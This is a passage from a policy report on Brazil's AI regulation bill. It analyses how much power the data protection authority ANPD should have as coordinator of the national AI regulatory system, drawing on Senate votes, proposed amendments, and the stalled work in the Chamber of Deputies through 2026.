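The ANPD influenced the June report. Gomes adopted the ANPD's definition of "relevant legal effects" almost word for word, along with its detailed provisions on human oversight of AI. He also thanked the ANPD, Anatel and CADE, among many others, for their help with the text. This doesn't prove that the ANPD's lobbying won it the coordinator's post.

The evidence for Data Privacy Brasil's influence is much weaker. Gomes's list of contributors in Senado Federal's agenda includes the Coalizão Direitos na Rede but not Data Privacy Brasil, although it ends with "among others". He also thanked the commission of jurists, which had included Bioni, but the jurists' draft had left the authority unnamed, so Bioni's part in it cannot explain the choice of the ANPD.

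Guedes is another possible link, since she spoke as a researcher at Data Privacy Brasil in 2023. But she was then arguing for a new, specialised authority, and her praise for the ANPD came after Gomes had chosen it. Data Privacy Brasil may have lobbied for the ANPD in private, but its public record suggests instead that it helped to shape the bill as a whole and then accepted the Senate's choice of coordinator.

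### The votes of December 2024

The committee had received another 49 amendments by early afternoon on 18 June. One, from Senator Fabiano Contarato, would have made every body in the SIA responsible for guidelines to protect workers, a lawyer for the trade union confederation CUT explained at the July hearing. Gomes's text gave this task to only one of those bodies, the Regulatory Cooperation Council. The lawyer said that Gomes had accepted part of the amendment and that CUT wanted the rest.

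At the start of the Senado Federal hearing, Gomes said that Brazil was ready to vote on AI regulation and suggested that the committee would do so that Thursday. It took another five months. His final report followed on 28 November, and the committee approved the bill on 5 December. The full Senate considered the bill under an urgency procedure on 10 December (Congresso em Foco, *Senado vota regulamentação da inteligência artificial e indicações para o BC*, 2024) and passed it that day.

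The ANPD kept its role through the last round of changes. In the version the Senate passed, as Vilela described it, the ANPD would coordinate the SIA in partnership with executive bodies. The bill still needed approval from the Chamber of Deputies and the President's signature.

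## How much power the coordinator should have

The Senate chose the ANPD as coordinator in December 2024, but its text gave the ANPD few ways to overrule another regulator. In the Chamber of Deputies, Data Privacy Brasil asked for a much stronger coordinator, while businesses worried about overlapping regulators. The government then proposed putting a council that included ministers at the top of the system. None of these proposals is law.

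### What the Senate text would give the ANPD

Data Privacy Brasil's *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025) presents the Senate's articles alongside the changes the organisation wanted. Article 45 would authorise the executive to set up the SIA, with the ANPD as coordinator. The other members would be the sectoral authorities, a council for cooperation between regulators (the Cria) and a committee of experts and scientists (the Cecia). The executive would list the system's member bodies.

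Two clauses of Article 46 let the ANPD make general rules. One lets it issue binding rules, in collaboration with the other members, on what organisations must publish about their use of AI, how they assess its impact and how they report serious incidents. The other lets it issue general rules on AI, without limiting the subjects or mentioning collaboration, and leaves specific rules to the sectoral authorities. The clauses are hard to reconcile, because there is little point in listing three subjects if the ANPD can make general rules on any subject. Article 48 is clearer, and requires sectoral authorities to respect the general rules when they write their own.

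The ANPD could also sign regulatory agreements with other members about how to coordinate their powers. For example, it could agree with Anvisa on who handles complaints about diagnostic software. But this doesn't help if either side refuses to sign.

Under Article 49, the ANPD could audit any high-risk system, or order an audit, regardless of which regulator normally supervises the company. It could also ask public bodies for details of the AI they develop or use. The article provides for the ANPD to investigate high-risk systems jointly with the sectoral authorities. The ANPD could not settle with a company without them, although a sectoral authority could settle alone.

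The ANPD would have the most power over economic activities that have no regulator of their own. Article 47 makes it the residual regulator for these activities, with full powers to write rules, inspect and punish. Senators Carlos Portinho and Mecias de Jesus tried to delete these powers. According to Senado Federal, they objected that the draft granted them twice and concentrated too much power in the coordinator. The Senate kept them in Article 47. Without these powers, companies in those activities would have had duties under the AI law but no AI regulator to enforce them.

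Article 16 gives the sectoral authorities the lead in classifying high-risk systems. They would decide which uses in their markets are high-risk, within the purposes set out in the law, and would receive the companies' impact assessments. A company that thought its system was not high-risk would make its case to them. The ANPD would issue general guidance on fundamental rights and publish a combined list of the sectoral authorities' decisions. Article 12 lets the ANPD reclassify a particular system, but only in collaboration with the sectoral authorities and after the company has had a chance to defend itself.

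### Data Privacy Brasil's objection

In September 2025 Data Privacy Brasil told the Chamber that this design created conflicts of jurisdiction between the ANPD and the sectoral authorities. The organization expected regulators to issue too many rules, some of them contradictory, leaving companies unsure which to follow.

The best evidence for this is in Article 25, on algorithmic impact assessments. One paragraph requires the ANPD to set general criteria for the assessments and decide how often companies must update them, and the next requires the sectoral authorities to regulate the criteria and the frequency. If the Central Bank acted first and required an update every two years, the ANPD could later require one every year. The Central Bank would then have to rewrite its rule, and banks that had planned around it would have to adjust.

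Data Privacy Brasil was also concerned that, if companies needed their own regulator's rules before carrying out an assessment, those with a slow regulator would escape the duty for longer than the rest.

Its answer was to strengthen the ANPD in four ways:

- The ANPD would set parameters and guidelines for sectoral rules, and sectoral authorities could issue specific rules only on that basis.
- It would have priority in opening investigations and could invite sectoral authorities to join when it saw a need.
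- It could review a sectoral authority's classification of a system as high-risk, on its own initiative or at someone's request.
- It would have the final word within the administration on how to interpret the law, on its own powers and on cases the law does not cover.

Some of these powers resemble those the ANPD requested from the Senate in May 2024. Data Privacy Brasil said it had modelled some of its changes on the LGPD, which already gives the ANPD final administrative authority on data protection. It also proposed limits. The ANPD would have to hold public consultations and hearings and study the likely effects of rules before issuing them, and companies could defend themselves when the ANPD reviewed a classification.

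The binding parameters are easier to justify than the other powers, because Article 48 already makes sectoral authorities respect the general rules. The main change is that these authorities would have to wait for the general rules before making their own. For impact assessments, the amendments expressly bar sectoral authorities from regulating the details until the ANPD has published its general regulation. This would prevent the double work in the Central Bank example, but any delay at the ANPD would delay every sector. Data Privacy Brasil partly dealt with this by writing a minimum method for the assessments into the law, so that companies would have something to follow in the meantime.

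Giving the ANPD the final word is more troubling because this would extend to disputes about its own powers. If the ANPD and Anatel disagreed about which of them should regulate an AI system on a phone network, the ANPD would be deciding its own case. Anatel could presumably still go to court, but the ANPD would have less reason to negotiate if it could always rule in its own favor first.

The proposed wording also leaves some of the old conflicts in place. The amended Article 16 would still let sectoral authorities prevail on technical matters, while giving the ANPD power to review their classifications. Article 49 would still provide for joint investigations alongside the ANPD's new priority. The review power covers classifications of systems "as high-risk", so it is unclear whether the ANPD could overturn a decision that a system was *not* high-risk, which is the decision most likely to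 leave people unprotected.

Data Privacy Brasil also wanted to add the competition authority, CADE, to the SIA. The Senate had given CADE the information and the access to training data that it asked for in 2024, but had not named it as a member. The amendments would make CADE a member and allow the joint investigations it had proposed, which need every participant's consent. This arrangement is much more cooperative than the one Data Privacy Brasil proposes between the ANPD and the sectoral authorities.

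### Palma's alternative

Palma's legal opinion supports part of this programme. She agrees that the ANPD's general rules should bind the whole system, and she would replace the bill's various "general criteria" and "general normative guidance" with a single category of binding general rules. She also thinks the residual regulator should do more than fill gaps, by looking after the soundness of the whole system and taking urgent measures when AI threatens people's rights.

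But she wants the coordinator to have no hierarchical power over the other members and thinks guidelines should only be recommendations, whereas the amendments would make sectoral authorities follow the ANPD's guidelines as well as its parameters. Data Privacy Brasil saw that its proposal might cause difficulties. In one of its questions to Palma, it described the power to set parameters in almost the same words as its amendment and asked how the ANPD's residual role would conflict with that power.

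One of the three coordination instruments Palma proposes is a unified agenda, which would bring together the regulators' plans for new AI rules. If the ANPD were about to regulate impact assessments, for example, the Central Bank could see this and wait or take part. That would prevent much of the wasted work that worries Data Privacy Brasil, without forbidding any regulator to act.

Coordinated decisions would let several regulators settle a matter together. Federal administrative law has allowed such decisions since 2021, but not in proceedings that involve sanctions. They would therefore be better suited to deciding whether a credit model is high-risk than to deciding whether to fine the bank using it.

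Her last instrument is a way to resolve conflicts between regulators. A network needs one because an agenda and joint decisions work only while its members cooperate. If the Central Bank and the ANPD still disagree after months of talks, somebody has to decide, or a bank they both regulate will have two incompatible instructions.

The two approaches are compatible on general rules, and they could be made compatible on interpretation. The LGPD gives the ANPD the final word on data protection without making the Central Bank its subordinate. The AI law could therefore give the ANPD a similar power over the meaning of the general rules, to use only if coordination failed. The rest of the amendments are harder to fit into Palma's model, because a coordinator that can reopen another regulator's technical decisions whenever it likes, and then rule on the extent of its own powers, is close to being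 that regulator's superior.

### Illustration: a credit model and a hiring tool

Suppose a bank uses AI to score loan applicants, and a chain of furniture shops uses AI to sift job applications. The Central Bank supervises the bank, but no sectoral authority supervises furniture shops.

| | Senate text | With Data Privacy Brasil's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| **Credit model: rules** | The Central Bank writes specific rules within the ANPD's general rules | The Central Bank writes specific rules once the ANPD has set parameters |
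| **Credit model: risk** | The Central Bank classifies it; the ANPD can reclassify it only in collaboration with the Central Bank | The Central Bank classifies it; the ANPD can review a high-risk classification |
| **Credit model: investigation** | The Central Bank, or the ANPD and the Central Bank jointly; the ANPD can order an audit | The ANPD has priority and can invite the Central Bank |
| **Hiring tool: rules, risk and investigation** | The ANPD | The ANPD |

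The credit model's classification could easily be disputed in practice. In May 2024 the consumer organisation Idec (2024) urged the Senate to classify credit scoring as high-risk, which the draft at the time did not do. If the Central Bank called the model high-risk and the bank objected, the amendments would let the bank ask the ANPD for a second opinion. Lenders might find this power useful, even though Data Privacy Brasil proposed it to protect people's rights.

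The amendments would change very little for the job applicants, because the ANPD would already have full power over the shops. Whether the ANPD has enough inspectors matters more to them. If it used its new priority to investigate banks and phone companies, it could have less time for the shops, which, unlike those companies, have no regulator of their own.

The Senate text has another weakness if the bank buys the hiring tool, because Article 47 assigns residual power by economic activity and banking has a regulator. On a literal reading, the ANPD would have full power over the tool when a furniture shop used it, but the Central Bank would be responsible when a bank did, although it knows no more about recruitment than the ANPD does. Job applicants could then have different protection depending on where they applied. This supports Data Privacy Brasil's view that the coordinator needs some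 power to act inside regulated sectors.

The government could also change who regulates the shops' hiring tool. The bill defines sectoral authorities as federal bodies that regulate particular areas of economic or government activity, so they need not be independent agencies. If the executive put the Labour Ministry on its list of SIA members as the authority for employment, the ministry could claim jurisdiction over the tool. The size of the ANPD's residual role would depend partly on that list.

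### Business and the Internet Steering Committee

Businesses wanted a narrower role for the ANPD than Data Privacy Brasil did. The business forum's 2025 priorities included avoiding overlap, and the bank in the illustration shows why. The bank already answers to the Central Bank for its credit models, and under the amendments it might have to persuade the ANPD too.

But giving the ANPD narrow powers would not by itself remove the overlap. The conflicting paragraphs on impact assessments are in the Senate text, which business helped to shape, and they would cause problems even if the ANPD had no new powers. Companies that operate in several sectors would also face several sets of specific rules, so they might be better off with a coordinator that could make regulators agree.

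The Internet Steering Committee (CGI.br), which brings together government, business, academics and civil society to set guidelines for the internet in Brazil, also supported the ANPD. Such support strengthens the ANPD's claim to be coordinator, but its supporters don't necessarily want it to overrule the Central Bank.

### The President's bill

The Senate text was open to legal challenge because it gave the ANPD new duties and a senator had proposed it. Article 45 only authorises the executive to create the SIA, which may have been meant to avoid this problem. But the articles after it still give the ANPD a long list of tasks. The President's bill of December 2025 does not have this defect.

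In the Senate text, the ANPD leads the system and takes guidelines from the Cria, for example when it sets criteria for impact assessments. The President's bill would keep the ANPD in the central role but add the Brazilian Council for Artificial Intelligence above it, where ministers could outvote the ANPD.

Data Privacy Brasil's amendments to the SIA, written three months earlier, would help the ANPD in a dispute with Anatel or the Central Bank by giving it the final word on interpretation. But they do little about possible supervision by a council of ministers, which would weaken that authority.

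The ANPD and Data Privacy Brasil had already accepted that the ANPD would not make AI policy alone. The ANPD's 2023 technical note left policy to the executive, and Data Privacy Brasil's amendments would have the ANPD contribute to a national AI policy, which implies that others would help write it. The new council would fit these positions only if it left the ANPD to apply the law.

### The bill in the Chamber

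The Senate sent Pacheco's bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025, about three months after passing it. In an act dated 29 April, Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, listed the members of a special committee to examine it. Luísa Canziani became the committee's chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro its rapporteur.

The *Plano de Trabalho* (2025) of the Comissão Especial do PL 2338/2023 scheduled public hearings from June to September, starting with the definition of AI and models of regulation. Ribeiro would then write his report for the committee to debate and vote on. Data Privacy Brasil addressed its amendments to the committee's advisers as the hearings were due to end.

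Ribeiro had still not finished his report in June 2026. Motta said that progress depended on talks with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). If the Chamber amends the bill, it goes back to the Senate, which can accept or reject the changes. Deputies who wanted to strengthen the ANPD would therefore have to persuade senators who had voted for a weaker coordinator.

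In July, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that the vote would have to wait until after the October elections. Ribeiro was still the rapporteur in late August, when PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported that he was continuing to work on such projects during the campaign.

By early December, after the elections, there was still no news of a vote on PL 2338/2023. In mid-November Motta had postponed a vote on a separate bill on big technology companies because its rapporteur was still negotiating with the parties (Oliveira and Feitosa, 2026, *Sem consenso, votação do PL das big techs é adiada na Câmara*).
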